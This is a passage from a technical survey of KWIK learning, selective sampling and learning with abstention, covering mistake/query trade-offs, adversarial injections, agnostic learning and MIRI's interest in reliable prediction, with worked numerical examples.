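- the number of queries is at most **T_ε**, plus a term of order d² · ln²(T/δ)/ε².

The learner doesn't need to know ε, so the best value for the stream applies automatically.

Inputs near the boundary add little to regret. If the true margin is 0.02, the better prediction is wrong 49% of the time and the worse one 51%, so choosing the worse one adds only 0.02 mistakes on average. But a query about that input takes as much of the person's time as any other. This is why T_ε is multiplied by ε in the regret bound but not in the limit on queries.

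In the extreme case, every input lies exactly on the boundary. The regret is then zero whatever the learner predicts, but with probability at least 1 − δ the learner will query the person in every round after the second. The rule therefore doesn't meet the KWIK requirements either, because the number of queries has no limit, although predictions made without a query are reliable against an adaptive adversary.

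The constants in the bound are again large, even when no inputs lie near the boundary. With two features, δ = 5% and no true margin below 0.5, the bound is about 524,000 queries in a million rounds, but only about 670,000 in 100 million. The selective Perceptron also takes the margin into account, but its query count has no comparable bound.

On an i.i.d. stream, the bounds can be stated in terms of how quickly inputs become rarer towards the boundary. The table gives the order of the query count for a million rounds and one feature, ignoring constants.

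| Share of inputs with a margin below ε | Queries |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 1,000,000 |
| Proportional to ε | 58,000 |
| Proportional to ε² | 14,000 |
| None, for some fixed ε | 190 |

If the share is proportional to ε, ten times as many answers reduce the excess error to about a tenth. Castro and colleagues observed this rate in their noisier simulations but did not prove it for their own rule. No algorithm can achieve a faster rate in general.

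Orabona and Cesa-Bianchi (2011), in *Better Algorithms for Selective Sampling*, compared the two approaches using an earlier version of the margin rule. They found the rule awkward because it had no setting for the number of queries, and in some experiments the learner queried every input for a long initial stretch. The rule performed much better after they added a parameter that scales θ.

Their theory doesn't explain this improvement. Lowering the parameter adds a term to the regret bound that grows exponentially as the parameter shrinks. For weights u of length 1, the term is about two mistakes at a setting of 1 and about 22,000 at 0.1. At the millionth input, the modified learner asks less readily than the original only if the parameter is below about 0.036, which makes the extra term more than two trillion.

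Orabona and Cesa-Bianchi also tightened the regret bound for BBQ. On an i.i.d. stream, BBQ reaches the same rates as the margin rule with the right κ, but the right κ depends on how many inputs lie near the boundary, which may be unknown. BBQ's number of queries is predictable because it is limited by T^κ rather than T_ε. In the experiments, both rules generally worked well with linear functions. With nonlinear functions, which the algorithms handle by using a much larger set of derived features, BBQ remained accurate but the modified margin rule did badly.

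### Beyond linear functions

The matrix A exists only for linear functions, or for functions that become linear after such a change of features. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with a general measure of uncertainty. The paper's algorithm, SAGE, works with any class F of functions that predict the average answer. It requires an online regression routine, which updates its predictions after each answer and whose total squared error is at most a known amount, Reg, above that of the best function in F. Reg is of order ln|F| for a finite class and of order d · ln T for linear functions.

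With two possible answers, the learner handles each input x as follows:

1. The regression routine estimates the average answer at x, and the learner predicts its sign.
2. The learner considers every function in F that has stayed close to the routine's estimates on the inputs it has queried. "Close" means that the squared differences add up to no more than a fixed allowance. For squared error, this is four times Reg plus a term that depends on δ and the length of the run.
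3. It finds the largest difference at x between any of these functions and the current estimate. This is the confidence width.
4. If the estimate is no further from zero than the width, the learner queries the person and passes the answer to the routine. Otherwise it doesn't query.

The method works because a routine with a small total error can't stay far from the true function for long. So with high probability, the true function is among those considered in step 2, and its value at x lies within the width. CAL's version space plays the same role when answers are noise-free, but here a function can remain in consideration without fitting the answers exactly.

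The number of queries depends on how often a stream can present inputs with a large width. The eluder dimension measures this. For a true function f* and a scale β, it is the length of the longest sequence of inputs x₁, x₂, …, x_m in which every xᵢ has some function fᵢ in F such that

- fᵢ differs from f* by more than β at xᵢ, and
- the squared differences between fᵢ and f* on all the earlier inputs add up to at most β².

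The eluder dimension is based on the longest sequence of inputs in which the earlier inputs leave each new input's answer open. It is the largest such length over all scales above the one of interest. It is of order d for linear functions in d dimensions and at most |F| − 1 for a finite class F.

The 1,024 cuts reach that maximum, with an eluder dimension of 1,023. The longest sequence lists the scores in descending order, the same order that forced the KWIK learner to make 1,023 queries. Each score s adds to the sequence's length because it is the first score in that order on which the cuts 0 and s disagree.

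Sekhari and colleagues prove the following bounds, again for the best value of ε and apart from logarithmic factors:

- regret is of order **ε · T_ε + Reg/ε**;
- the number of queries is of order **T_ε + Reg · (eluder dimension)/ε²**.

For linear functions, the second term of the query bound is of order d²/ε², as it is for Dekel and colleagues' rule. For the cuts, if the person answers 10% of requests wrongly, every true margin is 0.8. Ignoring constants, the regret bound is then about 9 mistakes, but the query bound is about 11,000 queries. A large eluder dimension thus leads to more queries without more regret.

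On an i.i.d. stream, a variant of the algorithm replaces the eluder dimension with a version of the disagreement coefficient that is never larger than the eluder dimension. For cuts, this coefficient is 2, and the query bound falls from about 11,000 to about 22.

Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Sekhari and colleagues show that for a stream of T rounds there is a class of √T functions for which any learner that makes fewer than √T queries can have a regret of at least √T, even when no input lies near the boundary. Over a million rounds, a learner that makes fewer than 1,000 queries on a class of 1,000 functions can make at least 1,000 extra mistakes. However, their general lower bound uses the star number rather than the eluder dimension. The two are similar for many common classes, but cuts have a star number of only 2, so the bound doesn't show that a learner of cuts needs thousands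 of queries.

The paper also covers the case where the person says only whether the learner's prediction was right, which can be quicker than choosing among many possible answers. The regret bound then either depends on the eluder dimension as well or grows with √T.

### Permission to abstain near 50%

All the margin rules can waste queries on requests that the person approves about half the time. The lower bounds for noisy answers come from the same kind of request. Zhu and Robert Nowak avoid the problem by letting the final rule abstain on such requests, in work published in 2022 and included in Zhu's thesis.

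An abstention has a fixed cost of 1/2 − γ, where a mistake costs 1 and γ is a small number such as 0.01. Abstaining is therefore slightly cheaper than tossing a coin, which is wrong half the time. The total cost is known as Chow's error:

(probability of a wrong answer) + (1/2 − γ) · (probability of abstaining).

The learner aims for a total cost at most ε above the error rate of the best rule that always answers.

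To see why this helps, take a single type of request and a confidence interval for its approval rate that is no wider than γ. There are three possibilities:

1. The whole interval is above 50%, and the learner predicts "approve".
2. The whole interval is below 50%, and it predicts "decline".
3. The interval contains 50%. The true rate is then within γ of 50%, so even the better answer is wrong at least 1/2 − γ of the time, and abstaining costs no more.

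One of these always applies, so the learner never has to determine whether a close case is above or below 50%. With γ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, 738 answers are enough by Hoeffding's inequality, however small ε is. A learner that must always answer, and wants to be within 0.1 percentage points of the best error rate on this type of request, has to distinguish 50.05% from 49.95%. That takes about 7.4 million answers by the same inequality.

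For a general class of functions, Zhu's algorithm needs on the order of θ · d/γ² answers, multiplied by a power of log(1/ε). Here θ is a disagreement coefficient and d measures the flexibility of the class, much as the VC dimension does. This restores the exponential saving without assuming that the noise is low. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* had already proved a similar result in 2021, but its algorithm had to track a version space. Zhu's algorithm needs only a standard regression routine, which is efficient for many classes.

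The algorithm abstains only where the true approval rate is close to 50%. Zhu contrasts it with "uncertainty-based" learners, which query as long as they can't tell which answer is more likely. For any sufficiently large budget of B queries, he constructs a problem in which such a learner uses too many queries on coin-flip cases, where either answer is harmless, and has an excess error of order 1/B. His algorithm reaches any target ε on the same problem.

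These guarantees assume an i.i.d. stream and a class that contains the true approval rates. They also depend on the penalty for abstaining and on the benchmark. The required number of answers grows like 1/γ² as γ shrinks, so the 738 answers in the example become about 74,000 at γ = 0.01. A learner that had to match the best rule that may itself abstain would need to tell approval rates just above 1/2 + γ from those just below, which again takes on the order of 1/ε² answers.

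Zhu suggests that in fields such as medical imaging, a human expert could decide the cases on which the learner abstains. The bound on queries covers only the answers needed for learning, and the expert's work continues afterwards. If the probability is close to 50% for 20% of a million later requests, the expert may have to decide up to 200,000 of them. With γ = 0.1, the theory counts each of these decisions as 0.4 mistakes, whatever the expert's time is worth.

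## What it costs never to be wrong

For some hypothesis classes, the KWIK ban on wrong predictions forces a learner to make vastly more queries. Any KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner with the same bound if it guesses instead of saying ⊥. The reverse conversion doesn't preserve the bound, because a mistake-bound learner that says ⊥ whenever it is uncertain may do so far more often than it would have been wrong.

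### A form with 20 boxes

Li and colleagues illustrate the gap with conjunctions, which are rules that are met only if every condition holds. Suppose each request is a form with 20 boxes, and the person approves it only if all the required boxes are ticked. The learner doesn't know which boxes those are.

A mistake-bound learner can start with a list of all 20 boxes and approve a form only if every box on the list is ticked. The list always contains every required box, so the learner never wrongly approves a form. When it wrongly declines one, it removes every unticked box from the list. Each mistake removes at least one box, so the learner makes at most 20 mistakes. If the person can also require a box to be empty, there are 40 possible conditions. The first mistake rules out 20 of them and each later mistake rules out at least one more, so the learner makes at most 21 mistakes, or n + 1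 for n boxes.

Li and colleagues state, without giving a proof, that a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) ⊥s for the same class. A short argument shows why:

1. Group the 20 boxes into ten pairs, and take all the forms that have exactly one tick in each pair. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them.
2. The environment sends these forms one after another, and the person declines them all.
3. Whichever form comes next, the required boxes could be exactly the ten that are ticked on it. The person would then approve this form and decline the other 1,023, because each of those leaves at least one of the ten boxes empty.
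4. All 20 boxes could also be required, in which case the person would decline this form too.
5. The earlier answers therefore never determine the next one, and the learner has to say ⊥ 1,024 times.

On the same stream, the mistake-bound learner predicts "decline" 1,024 times and is always right. By the same reasoning, the environment can force even more ⊥s, 184,756 in total, by sending every form with exactly ten ticks.

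Sayedi and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the answer is "yes" for exactly one of 2ⁿ possible inputs. A learner that predicts "no" until it is wrong makes one mistake and then knows the rule. A KWIK learner may have to output ⊥ 2ⁿ − 1 times, which is 1,048,575 times for n = 20.

### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues therefore let the learner make up to k mistakes and ask how many ⊥s it then needs. In their simplest rule, for k = 1, the learner predicts with the majority of the version space if the minority contains fewer than √|H| hypotheses, and otherwise outputs ⊥.

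For the 1,024 cuts of the running example, √|H| is 32. Each ⊥ before the first mistake removes at least 32 cuts, so the learner can output ⊥ at most 32 times before that mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than 32 cuts, which enumeration can handle without another mistake. The total is at most 64, compared with 1,023 when the learner may never be wrong.

A threshold that changes with the remaining budget does better. Let N(m, k) be the largest number of hypotheses that a learner can always handle with at most m ⊥s and k mistakes. When an input splits the version space into a majority and a minority, the learner has two options:

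- It can predict with the majority. If it is wrong, the minority remains, and it has m ⊥s and k − 1 mistakes left. This is safe if the minority contains at most N(m, k − 1) hypotheses.
- It can say ⊥. In the worst case the majority remains, and it has m − 1 ⊥s and k mistakes left. This is safe if the majority contains at most N(m − 1, k) hypotheses.

The learner is stuck only if both groups exceed their limits, which takes at least N(m, k − 1) + N(m − 1, k) + 2 hypotheses. The largest number it can always handle is one fewer:

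**N(m, k) = N(m, k − 1) + N(m − 1, k) + 1**

If the learner may not make mistakes, it has to use enumeration, so N(m, 0) = m + 1. If it may not output ⊥, it can use the halving algorithm, so N(0, k) = 2^(k+1) − 1. These values give N(1, 1) = N(1, 0) + N(0, 1) + 1 = 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the other values follow in the same way.

No deterministic learner can improve on these numbers for cuts, because an environment can split a set of cuts in any proportion. The table compares them with the general bound of Sayedi and colleagues, (k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1)).

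| Mistakes allowed | ⊥s needed for 1,024 cuts | General bound, rounded down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 43 | 64 |
| 2 | 16 | 30 |
| 3 | 9 | 22 |
| 5 | 5 | 19 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 |

The general bound is easy to calculate but becomes loose as k grows. For one mistake, Sayedi and colleagues also give a tighter bound of about √(2|H|), which is 45 here.

Allowing the learner one mistake saves 980 ⊥s. Allowing a second saves 27 more, and a third only seven more. If one mistake is as bad as 100 requests for a human answer, allowing exactly one mistake gives the best worst-case result.

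With one mistake and 43 ⊥s left, the learner predicts with the majority as long as the minority has at most 44 cuts. The environment's best move is to send a request with score 979, which 45 cuts would decline. The learner outputs ⊥, and its limit falls to 43. The next damaging request splits off 44 cuts, the one after that 43, and so on. Sayedi and colleagues recognise this as a well-known puzzle, which is to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, using only two eggs. The best strategy for the puzzle also moves up the building in steps that shrink by one floor.

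These bounds require the learner to find out about each mistake immediately, and a busy human may not provide that feedback. If the learner got feedback only when it answered ⊥, an environment could keep repeating an input that it gets wrong, and the learner could make the same mistake thousands of times. The model suits work in which errors come to light without anyone checking, for example because applicants complain when the learner wrongly rejects them.

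### Faster rules for large classes

Counting votes is impractical for a form with 100 boxes, which has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of required boxes. Sayedi and colleagues give a fast rule for disjunctions, which say "yes" if at least one of several conditions holds. Disjunctions are conjunctions with "yes" and "no" swapped, so the rule also works for the form. The learner sorts the boxes into required, optional and unknown, and looks at the unticked boxes on each form:

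1. If any of them is required, it declines.
2. If all of them are optional, it approves.
3. If exactly one is unknown and the rest are optional, it says ⊥. The answer shows whether that box is required.
4. If two or more are unknown and none is required, it declines. If this is wrong, all of them are optional.

Every ⊥ settles one box and every mistake settles at least two, so with 20 boxes the learner makes at most ten mistakes. If it makes M mistakes, it says ⊥ at most 20 − 2M times. Its mistakes and ⊥s together never exceed 20, the number of mistakes the simple mistake-bound learner may make. For n boxes, a more elaborate version makes at most n/3 mistakes and says ⊥ at most 3n/2 times, which is six mistakes and 30 ⊥s for 20 boxes.

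Demaine and Zadimoghaddam (2013), in *Learning Disjunctions*, reduced the number of mistakes to any chosen fraction of n while keeping the number of ⊥s proportional to n, but the constant of proportionality grows doubly exponentially as the fraction shrinks. They also proved that if the number of mistakes grows more slowly than n/log n, the number of ⊥s must grow faster than any polynomial in n. With cuts, a single mistake removes most of the ⊥s, but with forms, the number of mistakes has to grow almost as fast as the number of boxes to keep the number of ⊥s polynomial.

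The version space for linear rules with a margin contains infinitely many rules, so Sayedi and colleagues measure its volume instead of counting them. The learner draws random rules that fit all the answers so far. It predicts if nearly all of them agree, and says ⊥ otherwise. With k mistakes allowed, the number of ⊥s is of order R^(1/k) · log R, where R is the starting volume divided by the smallest volume that can remain at the end. For two features and a margin of 0.1, R is about 229. Ignoring constants, the learner needs about 1,250 ⊥s if one mistake is allowed and 82 if two are allowed.

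### A dimension for mistakes and "I don't know"s

In 2008, Li and colleagues asked for a "dimension" of a hypothesis class from which KWIK bounds would follow. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) gives one for yes-or-no answers.

They started from the Littlestone dimension, which applies to learners that must always predict. An environment can pick an input, wait for the prediction, and declare the opposite answer correct, as long as some hypothesis fits all the answers it has given. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the environment can force this way on any deterministic learner, and it equals the best possible mistake bound. For 1,024 cuts, the dimension is ten. If the cut can be any number between 0 and 1, it is infinite, because the environment can always halve the remaining range again.

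The extended version adds a budget of k mistakes. ELdim(H, k) is the largest number of rounds with a mistake or a ⊥ that an environment can force on any deterministic learner that makes at most k mistakes. It is zero if only one hypothesis is left. For k of at least 1 and a finite class with more hypotheses,

ELdim(H, k) = 1 + max over x and y of min(ELdim(H with answer y at x, k − 1), ELdim(H with the other answer at x, k)).

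The environment chooses an input x on which hypotheses disagree, and an answer y. If the learner predicts the other answer, y turns out to be correct and the learner uses up one mistake from its budget. If it says ⊥, the environment gives the other answer and the budget stays the same. The learner picks the option that leads to fewer ⊥s in the worst case. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that a learner that does this calculation for every input is optimal.

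For any finite class, the dimension is at most the largest t for which

C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ |H|,

where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from t. With 1,024 hypotheses and one mistake, t is 44, because the sum is 991 for t = 44 and 1,036 for t = 45. This agrees with the 43 ⊥s and one mistake in the table. Cuts always reach the bound, so no class of the same size is harder, whatever the mistake budget.

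In other classes, the learner can't gradually trade mistakes for ⊥s. Suppose the person accepts messages from everyone except at most three senders, out of infinitely many. A learner allowed three mistakes needs no ⊥s, because it can accept every new sender and remember the exceptions. If it is allowed only two, the environment can force any number of ⊥s. After two mistakes, every new sender could be the third exception, so the learner must answer ⊥ instead of guessing.

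For error-free yes-or-no answers, ELdim(H, 0) is exactly the best KWIK bound a deterministic learner can have, so Zhang and Chaudhuri partly answered the 2008 question. But their answer adds little when k = 0. A learner that may never be wrong has to say ⊥ whenever the remaining hypotheses disagree, so the dimension is just the longest run of ⊥s that enumeration can produce. The eluder dimension measures the same thing for yes-or-no rules. Zhang and Chaudhuri's answer also doesn't cover numerical outputs, such as the costs in the navigation example, or noisy answers, where the KWIK bound depends on ε and δ.

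### Never being wrong on a random stream

A learner that must never be wrong can often abstain far less on an i.i.d. stream, where no adversary controls the order of the inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied this problem as perfect selective classification in 2010 and 2012. Zhang and Chaudhuri describe the 2010 rule as an abstention principle inspired by CAL that guarantees zero error in the realizable case. The learner abstains on exactly the inputs that CAL would query, so the number of abstentions, like the number of CAL's queries, depends on how quickly the disagreement region shrinks.

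If a cut can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the KWIK bound and the Littlestone dimension are both infinite. But if the scores are evenly distributed, n random answers leave an undecided range that covers, on average, less than 2/(n + 1) of all requests, which is less than 2% after 100 answers. If the cut is in the middle and the person answers every time the learner abstains, the learner abstains about 18 times on average in 10,000 requests and never makes a mistake.

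Narrow intervals lead to far more abstentions, as well as more queries for CAL. *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction* (2016) counts El-Yaniv and Wiener's approach among those too conservative by design, because they abstain more than necessary in order to guarantee few errors.

Hanneke and Yang (2021) studied how a selective sampling learner can trade mistakes for queries. For cuts on a random stream, accepting mistakes saves few queries. If the learner stops asking after the first 1,000 of 10,000 requests and then uses the midpoint of the undecided range as its cut, it makes about 14 queries instead of 18, but also four or five mistakes. If it stops after 100 requests, it makes nine queries and about 50 mistakes.

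### Random streams with injected inputs

Many real streams are mostly random but contain some unusual or malicious inputs. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) modeled this case in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. In each round, an adversary either lets a random "clean" input through or injects one of its own choice. The learner sees the correct answer after every round but is never told which inputs are clean.

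The learner's loss is its number of mistakes on all inputs plus its number of abstentions on clean inputs. Abstentions on injected inputs don't count. This makes sense if the aim is to handle ordinary cases automatically and unusual ones safely. But a low loss doesn't limit the human's work, because the adversary can inject any number of inputs and a person may have to deal with every abstention.

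If the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs, it can do very well. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give the best rule so far. For cuts between 0 and 1, it uses a score of 1 + β · p, where p is the probability that a clean request falls in the undecided range and β is a number chosen in advance. For each request, the learner does the following:

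1. It calculates what the score would be if the answer were "approve", and what it would be if the answer were "decline".
2. If both results are more than three quarters of the current score, it abstains.
3. Otherwise, it predicts the answer with the higher result. If it is wrong, it narrows the undecided range.

Each mistake reduces the score by at least a quarter. The score starts at 1 + β or less and never falls below 1, so the number of mistakes is at most ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3). For 10,000 rounds and β = 10,000, the limit is 32 mistakes, however many inputs the adversary injects.

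The learner rarely abstains on clean requests because it abstains only when p is below 1/β. While the undecided range is wide, the learner predicts and risks a mistake, but a mistake would narrow the range. Once fewer than one clean request in 10,000 would fall in the range, a request that does is probably injected. Over T rounds, the expected number of abstentions on clean requests is at most 2T/β, which is two in this example.

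For other classes, the score has one term for each k up to the VC dimension d. The k-th term is β^k times the probability that the surviving hypotheses allow every combination of answers on k random clean inputs. The bound on mistakes becomes d times higher, and the bound on clean abstentions stays the same. Goel and colleagues handled each k separately and got a mistake bound of order d² · log T. They conjectured that d · log T was possible, and Blanchard and colleagues proved it.

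### When the learner doesn't know which inputs are normal

A learner that doesn't know the clean distribution has a much harder task, because it can't tell which past inputs were typical. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) showed that the cost must then grow with √T. Blanchard and colleagues explain the idea behind the proof.

Suppose 10,000 requests arrive in 100 blocks of 100. Each block draws at random from its own 100 kinds of request, and the person approves only one of those kinds. One secretly chosen block is clean, and the adversary has injected all the others. (The kinds in each block branch off from the approved kind in the block before, which keeps the VC dimension at 1.)

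A learner that declines every new kind of request will make about 63 mistakes, because the approved kind appears in about 63 of the blocks. One that abstains on new kinds until it has seen the approved one will make almost no mistakes. It abstains about 44 times per block, but only the abstentions in the clean block count, so its loss is about 44. The person must handle about 4,400 of the 10,000 requests.

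In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) extended this lower bound to the whole trade-off between mistakes and abstentions. For any α between 0 and 1, there is a class with VC dimension 1 on which every learner risks at least on the order of T^α mistakes or T^(1−α) clean abstentions. They also gave the first learner that works for every class of finite VC dimension without knowing the clean distribution, but its total loss could grow as fast as T^(3/4). Goel and colleagues had achieved a loss close to √T only for special classes, such as those with VC dimension 1.

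Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap with a learner whose total loss is of order √(d · T), which matches the lower bound. Their learner looks for past inputs whose answers would still be open if it knew all the other answers. It doesn't estimate how common each input is, because an adversary could distort any estimate by injecting many copies of one input. In any history, only on the order of d/β inputs would have made the learner abstain if they had arrived last. Clean inputs arrive in random order, so the newest one is equally likely to be any of the clean inputs so far. The chance of abstaining on a clean input therefore falls as more clean inputs arrive.

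The constants are still large. For 10,000 rounds, a VC dimension of 1 and the recommended β of 0.01, the proven limit is 650 mistakes.

Blanchard and colleagues also cover the case where the learner sees the answer only after it predicts and learns nothing when it abstains. A human supervisor does the reverse, answering when the learner abstains, and may never look at its predictions. All the learners that Blanchard and colleagues study find out when they make a mistake, and the limits on their mistakes depend on this feedback.

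The √(d · T) result also requires the adversary to choose its injected inputs in advance. If the adversary can react to earlier rounds, the known guarantees cover only classes with additional structure. For linear rules with p features, the mistake bound of Blanchard and colleagues contains an extra term of order p⁵ · log⁵T. With two features and constants ignored, this term alone exceeds the number of rounds for streams shorter than about 60 million rounds. Yu and Blanchard had asked whether a learner facing such an adversary can keep both kinds of error well below T for every class of finite VC dimension, and the new result doesn't settle the question.

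## When no hypothesis is exactly right, or the hypotheses cannot be inspected

A KWIK learner's predictions are reliable only if its hypothesis class contains the true rule. Its method for deciding when to query works only if it can check what the remaining hypotheses predict. Real problems often violate both conditions. People's decisions rarely follow a rule that a designer listed in advance, and a large neural network doesn't contain a list of hypotheses to compare.

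### Sure and wrong

Suppose the person in the running example approves requests with scores above 700, except those above 1,000, because such high scores usually come from a faulty form. The learner considers only single cuts, none of which matches these decisions. It asks about a request with score 640, which the person declines, and one with score 768, which the person approves. Every cut consistent with these answers approves a score of 1,010, so the learner predicts "approve" for such a request without asking. It will make the same mistake on every later score above 1,000.

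A single wrong answer from the human can mislead a CAL learner in the same way, but here all the answers were correct. They also all fit a cut of 700, so the learner has no sign that anything is wrong.

The type of error depends on which requests come first. If all scores are equally common and arrive in random order, the learner ends up approving everything above 1,000 in 93% of runs, which makes it wrong on 2.2% of requests. In the other 7%, a score above 1,000 arrives before any score from 701 to 1,000. The person declines that request, so the learner discards all lower cuts and from then on wrongly declines every request from 701 to 1,000, which is 29% of requests.

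The limit on queries still holds, so the learner goes on saving the human's time while it makes mistakes.

A larger class can solve this problem. The class of all intervals contains the person's rule, and a learner using that class would find the rule with about 24 queries on average, compared with 13.5 for a simple cut at 700. But that learner would fail if the person also declined a few scores in the middle. A class that allows for every exception contains every possible rule, and its hypotheses disagree on every input the learner hasn't seen, so the learner can only memorize.

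### Classes that are approximately right

Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relaxed the KWIK definition so that the hypothesis class only has to approximate the environment. They showed that an efficient learner of this kind leads to an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, as in the standard framework. But they found that learning can be substantially slower, even for simple problems.

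Let D be the largest error that the best hypothesis makes on any input. A learner can't guarantee an error below D on new inputs, and if it doesn't know which hypothesis is best, it can't always guarantee D either. Suppose the outputs are repair bills, D is 5 euros, and there are two hypotheses, "every repair costs 100" and "every repair costs 110". A bill of 105 is within 5 euros of both, so it rules out neither. The next bill could be anywhere from 95 to 115, so the safest prediction, 105, could be wrong by 10. If the learner is allowed an error of 10, it can predict 105 every time, but if it is allowed only 9, it has to ask about every new kind of repair for as long as the bills come to 105.

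An allowance of 2D is enough for any finite class. The learner discards a hypothesis when its prediction differs from an answer by more than D. It outputs ⊥ if the predictions of two surviving hypotheses differ by more than 2D, and otherwise predicts the midpoint between the lowest and highest surviving predictions. No answer can be within D of two predictions that are more than 2D apart, so the answer after each ⊥ removes at least one hypothesis. The learner therefore outputs ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times, the same bound as for enumeration.

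Linear functions are much harder. Taylor and colleagues note that the number of answers agnostic KWIK learning requires may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. For example, suppose a learner uses 200 features to predict how far each repair bill will be from the average. Some linear function is always right to within D = 5 euros, and the learner is allowed to be off by up to 10 euros.

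1. Each input is a list of 200 features, all equal to plus or minus the same number, chosen so that the list has length 1 as a vector.
2. There is a set of about 268,000 such inputs in which the dot product of any two lies between −1/2 and 1/2. (A random choice of this many inputs has a positive chance of meeting the condition.)
3. The environment sends these inputs one after another, and every answer is 0.
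4. When the next input x arrives, the weights 10x give a value of 10 at x and values between −5 and 5 at all the earlier inputs. They fit every answer to within 5 euros, so the true value at x could be as high as 15. The weights −10x fit equally well, so it could also be as low as −15.
5. No prediction is within 10 of both values, so the learner has to say ⊥ every time.

If the function were exactly linear, 200 ⊥s would be enough. With 400 features, an exactly linear function would need 400 ⊥s, but the same construction forces the learner to output ⊥ about 72 billion times.

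The rule for finite classes also requires the learner to know D. If the designer sets D too low, the learner may discard the best hypothesis and again become sure of a wrong answer.

A yes-or-no answer can't be slightly wrong, so Zhang and Chaudhuri count exceptions instead. They assume that some hypothesis is wrong on at most ℓ inputs, and that the learner sees the correct answer after every round. They prove that if the learner is allowed fewer than ℓ mistakes, an environment can sometimes force it to output ⊥ any number of times, even if the class contains only one hypothesis and the learner can randomize its predictions. A KWIK learner isn't allowed any mistakes, so a single possible exception can force it to ask about every new input.

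If the learner may make k mistakes, with k at least ℓ, a finite class needs at most

e · (k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k + 1 − ℓ))

mistakes and ⊥s together, where e is about 2.718. For the 1,024 cuts with up to three exceptions, this is 434 if the learner may make four mistakes, 164 for five mistakes and 86 for seven. When there are no exceptions, one mistake and 43 ⊥s are enough.

A learner can also do without a hypothesis class and ask the human whenever an input is too different from earlier inputs, but then it needs a reliable measure of similarity.

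### Unanimous prediction

There is some evidence that a learner can remain accurate in practice even when its class isn't exactly right. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, built a system that learns from a fixed batch of examples to translate questions into logical forms, which a computer can process. Like KWIK's enumeration algorithm, it answers only when all the mappings that fit the examples agree, and otherwise outputs "don't know". The paper calls this the unanimity principle.

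The model assumes that each word always contributes the same symbols and that the translation of a phrase is the sum of these contributions. Suppose there are three training examples:

- "cities in Iowa" becomes {city, IA}
- "cities in Ohio" becomes {city, OH}
- "area of Iowa" becomes {area, IA}

The system can now translate "area of Ohio", because its words are those of the second example, minus those of the first, plus those of the third. The same calculation on the outputs gives {area, OH}. But the system can't translate "area in Ohio", because the examples don't show whether the symbol "city" comes from "cities" or from "in", and different mappings that fit the examples would give different translations.

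KWIK's noise-free linear learner uses the same calculation for path costs. Khani and colleagues improve on it by requiring that no word contribute a negative number of symbols. This rules out some mappings, so the system can answer more often. In the example, it can also translate "Ohio" on its own, even though no combination of the three phrases produces it.

Infinitely many mappings may fit the examples if fractional contributions are possible, but the system needs to compare only two. It chooses the first from inside the set of consistent mappings, away from the set's edges, and picks the second at random from a small ball around the first. If the consistent mappings disagree on an input, those that give the same output as the first mapping form a slice of lower dimension than the full set. A random point has zero probability of landing on that slice, so the two mappings will disagree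 with probability 1. By contrast, two hypotheses drawn at random from a version space often agree by chance, so query by committee has no such guarantee.

The method can also handle errors in the training examples if their number has a known limit. The system then keeps every mapping that fits all but at most that many examples, so it says "don't know" more often. This takes more computation because the shortcut with two mappings no longer works.

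The system made no errors on artificial data. Khani and colleagues also tested it on GeoQuery, a standard dataset for this task that violates the model's assumptions. It again made no errors, but it recovered 70% of the individual symbols and 59% of the complete logical forms, leaving about four in ten questions without a complete answer. The proof doesn't cover data that violates the assumptions, so the perfect precision on GeoQuery may not hold on other such datasets.

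### Why alignment researchers took up KWIK

Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on aligning highly capable AI systems, wanted guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes". Their 2016 agenda cited KWIK as a precedent. *Reliable prediction*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that covers alignment, explains the need for such guarantees. PAC and online learning permit some errors, but in a high-stakes setting a single error can be catastrophic, and future inputs may not resemble the training data. Taylor and colleagues rejected conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers with a guaranteed hit rate, because a 95% hit rate isn't enough if even one error could be highly undesirable.

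Taylor and colleagues called their problem inductive ambiguity identification. A system should recognise when its training data leave the answer to a new case open, and ask a person only then. One of their examples was the tank classifier that learned to recognise the weather. They also report a case from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had prepared microscope slides of different kinds of bugs on different days. A classifier learned to tell the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

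Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* points out that an ordinary active learner might ask the wrong questions in the tank example. If it first learns to separate bright from dark pictures, it may show the person meaningless images of medium brightness to find the exact boundary. The person says none of them is a tank, and the learner concludes that tanks appear only in very bright pictures. It has refined the wrong concept, when it needed to notice that a second concept also fits the original pictures. The article suggests preventing the learner from learning the first concept again and checking whether it can find another that fits.

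Taylor and colleagues had two objections to using KWIK for this purpose:

- Efficient KWIK algorithms were known only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions with few dimensions.
- The guarantees require one hypothesis to be right, in the sense that its probabilities are always well calibrated.

It is hard to give a learner an exactly correct hypothesis, because the world is more complicated than any hypothesis that fits inside the system. An ideal learner would notice when none of its hypotheses can model what it sees and ask for help. The KWIK learner with the faulty forms can't do this, because it never asks about the scores that would reveal the problem. Agnostic KWIK learning removes the need for an exact fit, but it may need exponentially many queries, which Taylor and colleagues considered a severe limitation.

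### A prior with a grain of truth

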